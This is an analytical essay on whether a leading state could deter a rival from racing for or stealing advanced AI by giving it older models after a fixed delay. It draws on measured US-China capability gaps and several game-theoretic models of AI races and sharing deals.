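# Whether a guaranteed second place would make a rival state less likely to race for advanced AI or steal it

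## The offer of older models and the choices it leaves a rival

Lagged sharing is a proposed arrangement between two states that compete in artificial intelligence, in practice the United States and China. The state that is ahead (the leader) gives the other (the recipient) each generation of its AI models after a set delay. If the delay is twelve months and the leader keeps its word, the recipient never falls more than twelve months behind. The arrangement is meant to give the recipient less reason to race for first place or steal from the leader, because it would be sure of a reasonably close second place. Whether it would work depends on how the recipient responds. The recipient has several options and can combine some of them.

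### What would change hands

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, released or not. Training one produces a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. Some developers keep the weights private and let customers use the model only through an interface the developer controls. Others publish the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models for free. The best-known Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American laboratories keep the weights of their best models private.

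Model weights are expensive to make but cost almost nothing to copy. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, build on this fact in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025). They call a frontier model "non-rivalrous", meaning that one user's use of it takes nothing away from another's. A state can give away a copy of its weights and still run the model exactly as before, which it could not do with a missile. The same property helps a thief, who can copy the file and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice.

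Every running copy of a model occupies chips, so a promise of older models is worth less to a state that is short of chips, unless chips come with it. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions in July 2026, three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot planned to publish the weights within days, which would let other organisations run K3 on their own machines. Goldstein and Salib point out that a state with 10,000 times less computing power than its rival can run 10,000 times fewer copies of the same model. They therefore want the two countries to split the computing power for running models roughly equally, which is a far larger concession than handing over a file.

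The leader also has to choose how to deliver the models. If it hands over the weights, it can stop future deliveries but cannot take back earlier ones. If it offers access through an interface instead, it can watch how the recipient uses the model and end the access at any time, but the recipient will value this much less than having the weights.

### Four responses

The recipient can accept the offer and stop racing, accept it and keep racing, or refuse it and race. Racing here means spending heavily, or giving up some safety, to reach or pass the frontier before the other side. Whichever it chooses, the recipient can also try to steal the leader's newest model. The outcome of each choice depends on whether the sharing is conditional, so that it stops if the recipient races or steals, or unconditional, so that it continues regardless.

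| Recipient's response | Under unconditional sharing | Under conditional sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Accept and stop racing | Trails by the offered lag and saves the cost of the race | The same |
| Accept and keep racing | Trails by the offered lag or by its own lag, whichever is shorter | Falls back on its own lag once the leader notices |
| Refuse and race | Trails by its own lag | Trails by its own lag |
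| Steal as well | Has the current model and keeps receiving the older ones | Has the current model and loses later deliveries if the leader finds out |

Under unconditional sharing, accepting and racing on is at least as good for the recipient as refusing, unless acceptance itself does harm, such as humiliation or dependence. The offer itself gives the recipient no reason to stop racing, so it would slow down only if it came to want to win less or fear losing less. Under conditional sharing, a recipient that races would lose further deliveries, which deters it only as much as it values them.

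The reasons to race and the reasons to steal only partly overlap. A state races both to be first and for fear of ending up far behind. Receiving older models cannot make it first, but reliable deliveries could ease that fear. Stealing a model lets the recipient catch up only until the leader finishes the next one. The theft gains it only what the current model adds to the older one it already has, so a longer lag in the leader's offer leaves more to gain by stealing. Theft is also likely to be harder to detect than racing. In an earlier article, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) expect the most powerful systems to need industrial capacity so large that it is conspicuous, whereas copying a file needs none. Since the leader can punish only what it detects, conditional sharing would probably restrain racing better than theft.

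### The offered lag against the recipient's own lag

An offer of older models is worth something only if the models are better than what the recipient already has. Let L be the offered lag in months, and let G be the number of months by which the recipient would trail without any sharing. If the recipient continues its own work, it gains G − L months when L is smaller than G, and nothing otherwise. If it stops its own work, its lag changes from G to L, so when L is larger than G it falls L − G months further behind, though it saves the money that work would have required.

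So the size of G matters a good deal, and several groups have tried to measure it for China, usually using open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) scores each open-weight model on a common capability index and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best public model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. When Moonshot published the weights on November 4, the gap was 64 days. The gap grows by a day every day until the next release closes part of it, so any single figure depends on the date of measurement.

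Open-weight models trail closed ones by more in cybersecurity than in general capability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's list of its findings, *Open-weight models*, dates that result to October 16, 2026, and includes a figure from May of four months for general capability. The UK's AI Security Institute found a slightly smaller gap in cybersecurity with two slightly older Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them level with closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

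The estimated gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private. This may be because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. If so, the private tests are a better guide to what a recipient lacks, and the three-month figure somewhat understates China's lag. A lag of a few months can also look much larger in test scores. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in a joint British and American government test in July, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models.

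These figures give the value of an offer by subtraction. The table shows how many months a recipient in China's position would gain if it kept up its own work.

| Offered lag | General ability (own lag 3 months) | Cybersecurity (own lag 6–7 months) | Private benchmarks (own lag 8–10 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| 6 months | nothing | 0–1 month | 2–4 months |
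| 3 months | nothing | 3–4 months | 5–7 months |
| 1 month | 2 months | 5–6 months | 7–9 months |

Offering China public American models twelve months after their release would thus give it almost nothing at present. In December 2026 China would receive the American models of December 2025, but Chinese developers have already published a model about as good as the best public model of early September 2026. If China stopped racing in return, it would fall back by about nine months in general ability. It is hard to see why a government would agree to that, even if it thought a race was dangerous.

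The offer might still have some value as insurance, because G can grow. On November 16, 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese entities rent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If measures like these stretched China's own lag to eighteen months, a guaranteed lag of twelve months would put it six months ahead of where it would otherwise be. The offer would also gain value if AI systems began to speed up AI research and the leader pulled away. But the recipient would then be relying on the promise just when the leader had most to lose by keeping it.

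### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these measurements compare models the public can use, but the leading laboratories have stronger ones they have not released. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Let U be the number of months a laboratory has a model before releasing it. China's own lag behind the best model in existence is then G + U, minus any head start Chinese laboratories have with their private models.

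The starting date of the delay therefore matters. If the twelve months run from the day the leader has the model, the offer beats China's own efforts in general ability only when U is longer than nine months, and in cybersecurity only when U is longer than five or six. If they run from public release, U drops out of the comparison and the offer is worth nothing, as before. The true delay behind the leader's best model is then twelve months plus U. No public measurement of U appears to exist, so a recipient would have to guess at it, and would have reason to suspect that the leader's own figure was too low.

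One case gives a rough idea of how long an unreleased ability stays exclusive. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and gave it only to selected defenders of important software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that about five months later anyone could get GLM-5.3, which had similarly strong cyberattack abilities and weak safeguards. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but their figure is close to the independent estimates. For this ability at least, access six months after the announcement would have come too late to matter to a rival. Access after three months would have been valuable, but it would also have given the rival a tool that Anthropic thought too dangerous for general release.

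A laboratory may also decide never to release a model because it is too dangerous or more useful if only used internally. A promise that covers only released models would exclude that model, which might be the one the recipient fears most.

### Who has proposed sharing with a rival

Goldstein and Salib come closest to a full argument for sharing, although they want equality rather than a fixed lag. In the earlier article they compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a 9.5-mile head start might sensibly run, but two runners who start level should both prefer to cancel the race, because each has a real chance of being shot. By the same reasoning, they argue, China's progress should make the United States less eager to race. They grant that a lead in AI may have momentum, with each further step ahead worth more than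 the last, but reply that at a near tie the first steps are worth the least and the opponent can match them. This reply is weaker than the footrace argument. If leads compound, a small step at the start is valuable for the larger leads it makes possible, and a state that expects this may race hardest when the two are level.

Their later article applies the reasoning to sharing. Because copies are free, the laggard can catch up instantly whenever the leader shares, so no one gains a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The argument depends heavily on the laggard catching up instantly. Lagged sharing deliberately keeps the leader ahead for the length of the delay, and the argument fails if the leader can gain and use a decisive advantage in less time than that.

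Goldstein and Salib call even a simple mutual promise to share frontier models naive, because either side could secretly develop a better model and share an inferior one. Under lagged sharing, the two sides agree that the shared model will be inferior, but the recipient cannot easily tell whether it is twelve months old or twenty, or whether the leader removed some of its abilities before sharing it.

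Goldstein and Salib's remedy is a joint laboratory that would merge leading American and Chinese developers, with funding from both governments. It would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country. As long as the laboratory is the best in the world, each country knows it has access to the most advanced AI. That condition is demanding, because each government would still have to satisfy itself that the other had nothing better elsewhere. Goldstein and Salib answer that only the very best models need monitoring. They point to the inspections under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, but concede that these broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine.

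Under a more modest proposal, called strategic benefit-sharing, the United States would give competitors narrow AI systems that help mainly with defence, and possibly general models one to three generations old. In return, the competitors would commit credibly to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal American model weights. The leader would give up less than in a joint laboratory, and so may get less restraint in return. A state that gives up its own frontier programme may want a share of power as well as useful products, such as a say over how the leader uses its best models. The offer could also backfire, since a state that expects a reward for slowing down has a reason to speed up first so that it can demand more.

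No government appears to have offered a rival its older models on a schedule. The United States and China have agreed to much smaller measures, none of which transfers a model. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for serious incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). By November the plan for the dialogue also covered the exchange of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That month the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The nearest American practice to offering older models is the licensed sale of an older chip, the H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on his return from the November meeting that American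 laboratories needed to keep their lead, AsiaOne reported. For now, the models shared free of charge between the two countries are mostly Chinese, because Moonshot and Z.ai publish their weights for everyone.

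## How a guaranteed share changes the gains from winning and the cost of losing

A rival state will race if it expects to gain more than it gives up by racing. Offering it older models makes coming second less bad. How much this slows the rival depends on how much worse second place still is than winning, and on whether the rival keeps the models if it races.

### The basic comparison

Let W be the value to the recipient of winning, and s the value of coming second when the leader shares. Losing is worth 0 if the leader does not share. Let p be the recipient's chance of winning if it races, and c the cost of racing. A recipient that does not race is certain to come second.

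Without sharing, the recipient races if pW is greater than c. Under unconditional sharing, a recipient that races and loses still gets s, so racing only adds a chance of moving up from s to W, and the recipient races if p(W − s) is greater than c. Under conditional sharing, a recipient that races gives up s, so it races only if pW − c is greater than s.

The table gives an example with W = 100, p = 0.2 and c = 10. The numbers are purely illustrative.

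| | No sharing | Unconditional, s = 40 | Unconditional, s = 60 | Conditional, s = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value of racing | 10 | 42 | 58 | 10 |
| Value of not racing | 0 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Recipient's choice | Race | Race | Stop | Stop |

Unconditional sharing at s = 40 cuts the gain from racing from 10 to 2, but the recipient still races. To stop it, the leader would have to raise s above 50, or in general above W − c/p. Under conditional sharing, any s above 10 is enough, or in general any s above pW − c. The conditional threshold is always p times the unconditional one, so here the leader can prevent racing by offering a fifth as much.

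A stronger rival is harder to deter. With p = 0.5, unconditional sharing works only if s is above 80, and conditional sharing only if s is above 40. Chinese developers trail by a few months on most measures, so their government may think its chance of winning is closer to a half than to a fifth, although China's shortage of chips may lower that estimate.

The comparison leaves out the recipient's own models, which it still has if it races and loses, and which may be better than what the leader offers. Let r be their value. Under conditional sharing, the recipient then races if pW + (1 − p)r − c is greater than s. In the example, where s = 40, racing is worth 26 if r = 20, so the recipient still stops. If r = 50, racing is worth 50 and the recipient does not stop. When the leader offers its models after a twelve-month delay to a state that is three months behind, r is greater than s, and monitoring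 cannot change that.

### How much monitoring the condition needs

Under conditional sharing, let q be the chance that the leader notices the recipient racing and withholds everything. The recipient races if pW − c is greater than s(p + q − pq), so a generous offer can make up for weak monitoring. In the example, a 7 per cent chance of detection is enough to stop the recipient from racing when s = 40. The leader needs about a 38 per cent chance when s = 20 and certain detection when s = 10.

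These figures depend on the leader noticing in time. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines what happens when it does not. In the paper's model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. Each firm profits from its own progress and loses from its rival's. If the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that ends their profits. In one version, a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys the result, after a fixed lag. A firm that breaks an agreed pace can then sprint unseen for the whole lag, and it keeps its lead when its rival responds.

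The effect of the lag, the time before hidden progress comes to light, depends on the risk of disaster. When the risk is low, the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown at any lag, and when it is high enough, they can sustain one at every lag. In between, a slowdown holds only if the lag is shorter than a critical length. Under conditional sharing, the lag corresponds to the months in which a recipient could train a frontier model in secret and still collect its deliveries, which is different from the delay in an offer of older models. Fudenberg and Koh write about firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

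A state that really does stop is also harmed if its rival is slow to find out. Fudenberg and Koh found in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that two firms that would each stop if the other did can keep racing until disaster, because neither expects the other to learn that it has stopped soon enough to follow. A recipient that gives up its frontier programme would need a quick way to prove that it has done so.

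### Weight security and the size of the prize

The value of second place also comes up in a debate about how well laboratories should guard their model weights. Theft works much like unconditional sharing with a short delay, but without the leader's consent. If access to older models weakens a rival's motive to race, easy theft should weaken it too, and better security should strengthen it.

In *Hot Take*, Jordan argues this by considering two extremes in the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does every kind of mental work at least as well as the most capable people. If anyone could steal any model as soon as it was trained, training one would bring no profit or strategic advantage, and only a philanthropist would pay for it. If theft were impossible, the first state or company to reach AGI could dominate everyone else, so every state and company would have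 a strong reason to race. Real security is somewhere in between, and Jordan infers that each improvement in security makes racing more attractive. In the terms used above, better security moves s towards 0.

Jordan also provides the best evidence against the argument. States could almost certainly steal models from the largest American laboratories, yet OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single funding round with the stated aim of building AGI. Moonshot spends heavily on models it then gives away. This is probably because a copied model comes without chips or customers, and a few months of exclusive use are worth a great deal. If so, giving a rival access to a year-old model would also do little to reduce the gains from winning. But this evidence is about companies, and a government that races out of fear for its security might respond differently.

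Defenders of tight security can also reply that it lowers p, the chance of winning, because a state that steals the leader's current model can use it to speed up its own research. Security then has two opposing effects, since it also widens the gap in value between winning and coming second. Suppose that under weak security second place is worth 40 and p is 0.3, with W and c as before. The recipient then gains 8 by racing. If tight security reduces second place to 0 and p to 0.15, the gain falls to 5. If p falls only to 0.25, the gain rises to 15. Nobody appears to have measured either effect, so security can encourage racing, but whether it does so on balance is unknown.

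A leader that expects to keep its lead can spend part of it on safety tests or negotiation, while one that expects a theft next month has reason to hurry. But a rival that cannot see the leader's models may assume the worst and speed up. It could learn something from older models, but only about where the leader stood when the delay began.

### Two models of the loser's share

In the example, the recipient was deterred because s was set at 40 or 60 out of 100. Two formal models of the AI race show how much this result depends on that assumption.

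In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when it would be in the interest of both of two rival states to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans in virtually every economically relevant field. One state starts ahead, and each either races or pauses. A state that pauses takes every precaution and loses speed, but it can still win. A state that races is faster, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, in which case both states lose C. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1, so second place is worth 0.3 if the advantage is 0.7 and nothing if it is 1.

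The outcome depends largely on how bad the states think a loss of control would be. If they fear it enough, both pause, and if they fear it too little, both race, especially when they are nearly level. At intermediate levels of fear, under some conditions both would pause if each trusted the other to do so, and under others the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller winner's advantage lowers the level of fear at which pausing becomes the better choice.

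The table shows the size of the effect, calculated from their formulas, for a laggard that would win one time in five if both states made the same choice. The calculation uses the lower of their two settings for technological uncertainty.

| Value of second place (safe win = 1) | C above which the laggard pauses if the leader pauses | C above which the laggard pauses if the leader races |
|---|---|---|
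| 0 | 3.1 | 14.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 5.3 |

A better second place makes a large difference in both columns. But under lagged sharing the leader would normally keep developing new models, so the right-hand column is closer to the laggard's position. Even when second place is worth 0.6, the laggard pauses only if it thinks a loss of control would be more than five times as bad as a safe win would be good. Pausing removes little of the danger, because the leader still runs the same risk.

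Roussel and colleagues' model cannot be used to determine how much sharing would help. They vary the winner's advantage directly, but don't model how sharing an AI system might reduce it. Their contest also ends as soon as one state has superintelligence, before the loser would receive a copy.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes a bleaker view of second place. Two states can each deploy AGI, which has a total value of V. With probability π it is safe. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D, whichever of them deployed it. The state that deploys first pays an investment cost I, and the other gets a share f of the value. The expected payoffs are:

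- for the state that deploys first, (1 − f)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the state that follows, fπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. For any share below one half, the state prefers to go first once V exceeds I/((1 − 2f)π), however large D is. Tan calls the range of values in which a state deploys despite expecting a net loss, because it would rather lead than follow, the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this region because it makes deployment less worthwhile without making either state wait.

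In the basic model Tan sets f, the follower's share, close to zero, on the ground that the first AGI would dominate every field from research to weapons. Tan then works out what a guaranteed share would change. With illustrative values of π = 0.8, D = 200 and I = 10, and no share for the follower, a state deploys once V passes 12.5, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 62.5. A share of 25 per cent raises the trigger to 25, and a share of 40 per cent raises it to 62.5. But at 40 per cent the first mover gives away so much that deployment has a positive expected value only above about 104, so the suicide region, where states deploy at an expected loss, remains. It closes at a share of about 44 per cent.

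That figure is high, and it approaches one half as the possible catastrophe gets worse. Tan has in mind a windfall clause, a treaty under which the winner pays out part of its gains, and negotiators could set that payment at any level. The leader cannot similarly choose the value of an older model, because that value depends on what the newer model can do. For lagged sharing to eliminate the suicide region by itself, last year's model would have to be worth almost half as much as AGI.

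The two models differ on whether fear of catastrophe restrains states. In the model of Roussel and colleagues it can, because pausing makes a state's victory safe if it still wins. In Tan's it does not, because waiting only lets the rival carry out the same risky deployment. Tan's conclusion would weaken if waiting led the rival to wait too, since both could then use the time for safety research. In both models, though, a more valuable second place reduces racing. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a related effect among firms, which race above a critical market size even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

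### Decisive advantage

How much the loser keeps depends on what the winner can do with its lead. If the lead is decisive, the loser keeps only what the winner allows. A year-old model could still help the recipient write software and design drugs, but it could not protect the recipient from a state whose newer models could break into the recipient's networks or locate its missile submarines. With a lead that large, s in the basic comparison would fall close to 0, and the recipient would race much as if it had received no offer.

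In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that states should not assume a lead in AI would let them dominate their rivals. They find it at least as plausible that dominance requires a large gap in capability, such as level 30 against level 15, as that a one-level lead is enough once AI reaches some level, which is the usual view. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which an advanced model cannot manufacture quickly, and a state that wanted to dominate a nuclear power would have to overcome its deterrent.

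They also doubt that anyone could gain so large a lead. Returns to more computing power and data diminish, and followers can train their own models on the answers the leader's models give. A rival could also close much of the gap by theft. On a five-level scale of computer security, where the fifth level would withstand the best-resourced states, they place AI companies at level two or three. A state that expected to fall under another's control soon might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

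The main objection is that AI could improve itself so quickly that a small lead becomes enormous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such speed would make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems, and then no state would hold the advantage. This is a good reason for the leader not to race, but it does little to support an offer of older models, because last year's model would protect a rival no better against an uncontrolled AI than against a hostile state.

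The argument about theft and sabotage also raises a problem for sharing. The recipient might use both to stop the leader getting too far ahead. If it gave them up in exchange for older models, the leader could more easily gain a decisive advantage, and the recipient would then have only the leader's promise to rely on.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff tables show what a better second place could achieve. On the view they oppose, each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Each state then does better by racing, whatever the other does. They lower the payoff when both race to 1, because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, because they doubt it would bring a decisive advantage. A state then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but if its rival races, it still gets 1 by racing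 and 0 by holding back.

That 0 looks too low by their own reasoning. They say in a note that losing is much less frightening without a decisive advantage, since the winner cannot dominate the others, who may catch up in time. The numbers only rank the outcomes, so a higher value matters only if it changes the order. If second place ranked above a race between both states, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that raced. A reliable supply of recent models might be enough to move second place up.

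The recipient will decide based on its own beliefs, and much of what it reads from America would lead it to put s low. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on the competition with China, argues that AI will soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations and that the United States and its allies must stay ahead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND, is more cautious, treating it as an open question whether an early lead in AGI would bring lasting economic dominance or only temporary gains. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces an all-out race to the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage. If that expectation drives the recipient, receiving older models will not slow it until the expectation changes.

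The possibility of a decisive advantage also limits how long the delay can be. Suppose the leader needs T months to turn a new model into dominance, the offered lag is L months, and the recipient's lag without sharing is G months. If L is longer than T, the shared model arrives too late to prevent domination. If G is shorter than T, the recipient would catch up in time without help, so sharing only gives it better models sooner. Sharing therefore prevents domination only when L is shorter than T and T is shorter than G.

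Leaving unreleased models aside, China's G for general ability is about three months, so the delay would have to be shorter than that. If G grew to eighteen months and T were twelve, a six-month delay would protect the recipient, but a twelve-month delay would leave it no margin. Nobody knows T, and it would probably shrink as AI took over more of the research. To reassure a fearful recipient, the leader would have to set the delay below the shortest T the recipient considers plausible, and so give up most of its lead.

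## A bargain in which the rival stops racing and the leader keeps sharing

The comparisons so far have assumed that the leader keeps sharing its models. But the leader gives up part of its lead with each model it shares, so the recipient has reason to doubt that it will continue. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses both sides' choices together, in a model where no outside authority can enforce an agreement. The leader can stop sharing and the laggard can start racing at any time, so a deal lasts only as long as neither gains by breaking it. The paper is a preliminary draft, but it is probably the closest formal work to lagged sharing.

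### The moves and the payoffs

Two states each have a stock of AI knowledge, counted in units. The leader starts ahead by some number of units, the gap. Each period has four steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1.
2. Research may produce a discovery, which adds one unit to that state's stock. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident or a tool that criminals misuse, and a failure harms both states.
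3. Both states learn whether one of them has reached transformative AI, a breakthrough big enough to change the strategic situation.
4. The state with more knowledge decides how much of it to share.

Nobody knows how much knowledge transformative AI requires. Each discovery that pushes the frontier forward has the same small chance of producing it. It might arrive with the next discovery or after fifty more, so neither state can plan to break a deal just before it does. The laggard can win only by overtaking the leader, because the discoveries the leader has already made did not bring transformative AI.

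A state receives the full value of a unit of knowledge each period if it alone holds that unit, and half if both states hold it. A leader that shares a unit therefore loses half the benefit even though it keeps its own copy, because part of the value came from its rival not having it. Once one state reaches transformative AI, it receives a prize and the other suffers a loss in every later period, and neither can make any further moves.

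Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older unit of research, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing, or the laggard does any research, the deal ends for good and a race begins. The only exception is the discovery that brings transformative AI, after which the leader shares nothing. Stafford and Trager suggest that in practice the leader might hand over all its research up to a certain date, which is very close to lagged sharing.

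Both states can gain from this bargain. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets new knowledge without paying for research. Fewer failures occur because only the leader is trying out new technology. In the model, anything the leader has already tested is safe for the laggard to use. That assumption suits an industrial process better than an AI system with strong cyberattack abilities, which a new owner can use to do harm however carefully the first owner used it.

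### Too close and too far

The Hopeless Laggard effect is Stafford and Trager's name for the idea that a race is easiest to avoid when one side is far ahead. They find that it holds only when AI advances short of transformative AI are worth little enough. If these advances are worth very little, a distant laggard gives up on its own and the leader shares nothing. If they are worth somewhat more, even a distant laggard would do research for the everyday benefits. The leader may then share anyway, but only if failures from the laggard's research would harm the leader enough.

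When ordinary advances are worth more still, a leader with a very large lead prefers to keep its discoveries and accept a race it will almost certainly win. A deal then requires a gap in a middle range, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect, because a laggard close behind has too good a chance of winning to accept. If ordinary advances are valuable enough, no gap makes a deal possible. AI is already commercially valuable enough that Chinese companies would surely go on developing it even with no prospect of a decisive breakthrough, so the Hopeless Laggard effect looks like a poor guide to the present race.

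In the paper's example of the Goldilocks effect, research yields a discovery four times in ten, and one frontier discovery in ten brings transformative AI, so under the deal transformative AI arrives after 25 periods on average. Failures from one state's research reduce each state's payoff by an average of 0.25 a period. A unit of knowledge is worth 0.9 a period, the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 4. Both states value a payoff next period at 95 per cent of the same payoff now.

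The laggard breaks the deal at a gap of 1, both states keep it at a gap of 2, and the leader breaks it at a gap of 3 or more. The table shows why, using values calculated from the paper's assumptions. Each value is a total over all future periods and excludes the benefits of knowledge the states already have.

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's value from the deal | Laggard's value from racing | What a race would cost the leader | What the leader saves by not sharing |
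|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −2.4 | 1.7 | 11.7 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 24% | −2.4 | −4.7 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 17% | −2.4 | −8.2 | 8.1 | 8.6 |

The laggard keeps the deal if it prefers the deal to racing, and the leader does so if it would lose more from a race than it would save by withholding a unit. Even at a gap of 2, the deal has negative value for the laggard, which would be better off if all research stopped and accepts only because a race would be worse. The leader's margin is also thin, since it would lose 9.3 from a race and save 8.6 by withholding a unit.

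More surprisingly, higher stakes make this deal easier to reach, because a leader that fears losing will give up more to avoid a race. If the loser's loss falls from 4 to 1, the laggard is willing to give up the race at any gap, but the leader never shares. At a gap of 1, the leader would lose only about 7.4 from a race, less than the 8.6 it saves by withholding a unit. In the simple comparison of racing with second place, a bigger prize only made the recipient more eager to race. Both effects are present here, so the deal survives only where the leader's fear of losing is strong enough and the laggard's hope of winning is weak enough.

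### Units and months

Converting the example's units into time allows a comparison with measured gaps. The leader needs 2.5 periods per discovery, so a gap of 2 is five periods, or a fifth of the average wait for transformative AI. If that wait were five years, the deal would work at a gap of about twelve months and fail at six or eighteen. China's gap of about three months in general ability would put it well inside the range where the laggard prefers to race. The numbers in the example are illustrative, so the exact months mean little, but it seems fairly safe to conclude that a rival which has almost caught up has the least reason to accept. Cooperation does occur at a gap of 1 for some other values, but Stafford and Trager note that this may be an artefact of counting knowledge in whole units, and that a laggard might always refuse when the gap is close enough to zero.

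*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on agreements to restrain AI development, separates two measures of a lead. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. The catch-up time is how long the leader would stay ahead if it stopped advancing. In Stafford and Trager's model, the two states do research at the same speed, so the two measures agree on average. A follower short of chips would need longer than the calendar lag to catch up, so the leader has less to fear from a race. American export controls might therefore make China more willing to accept a deal and the United States less willing to offer one.

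A fixed delay in months produces a larger gap in units if AI research speeds up, because the leader makes more discoveries in the same twelve months. A gap that was workable at first could then grow until the leader would rather stop sharing. To keep the deal going, the leader would have to shorten the delay as progress accelerated.

### When one side cannot check the other

Stafford and Trager also study two versions of the model in which one side cannot see what the other is doing. In the first, the laggard can do research in secret. If the research goes well, it may reach transformative AI before the leader, and if it goes badly, the deliveries continue and it falls no further behind. But it cannot make much use of its discoveries without revealing the research, and a failure would also expose it and end the deal.

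For some parameter values in the model, the laggard gains by cheating, so the leader foresees this and never agrees to share. For others, the laggard keeps its word even though nobody can check, for instance because transformative AI is a long way off or because failures are likely or would be very harmful. Even a laggard that could never be caught may prefer to save the cost of research, since it gets the leader's discoveries anyway. This offers little reassurance to governments that expect transformative AI within a few years, because the sooner they expect it, the more a laggard might gain from a secret programme.

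Stafford and Trager think large-scale cheating would probably be visible, since it needs staff and equipment. They even suggest that the chance to cheat a little could help by making a laggard more willing to sign. A small secret programme might not worry the leader enough to stop the leader from signing. With AI, though, the leader would need to be confident that a small programme could not produce a large advance.

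In the second version, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader promises to share one unit at fixed intervals. Discoveries come irregularly, so the gap between the two states now widens and narrows. After a long period with few discoveries, the leader may have nothing left to share that the laggard lacks. The laggard cannot tell whether the leader is unlucky or cheating, and the deal collapses. Such deals can still hold if discoveries are moderately frequent and moderately valuable, and each is unlikely to bring transformative AI.

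A schedule of agreed improvements might be easier to trust than a fixed delay, because a recipient can test whether a newly delivered model is better than the last one more easily than it can establish the model's age. But the leader could keep to the schedule exactly while moving much further ahead in private. Stafford and Trager reply that a laggard which cooperates has already conceded transformative AI to the leader, so it loses nothing more if the leader makes hidden progress towards it. A government that worries about how soon the breakthrough will come, and how well it could prepare, would probably disagree.

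### Why sharing can last where payments fail

Instead of sharing technology, the leader could pay the laggard to stay out of the race. Stafford and Trager find that payments work in some cases where sharing does not, but that in other cases these deals break down.

A laggard that receives only money does not advance, so the gap grows with each of the leader's discoveries. As it grows, the leader has less to fear from a race and will pay less to prevent one. Suppose the laggard would at some point be so far behind that it would give up without being paid. The leader will stop paying at that point. The laggard can foresee this and does better to start racing a little earlier, while it still has a chance. The leader can foresee that too, and stops paying earlier still. Each step of this reasoning moves the deal's collapse closer to the present, until the two sides have no reason to make the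 deal. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race.

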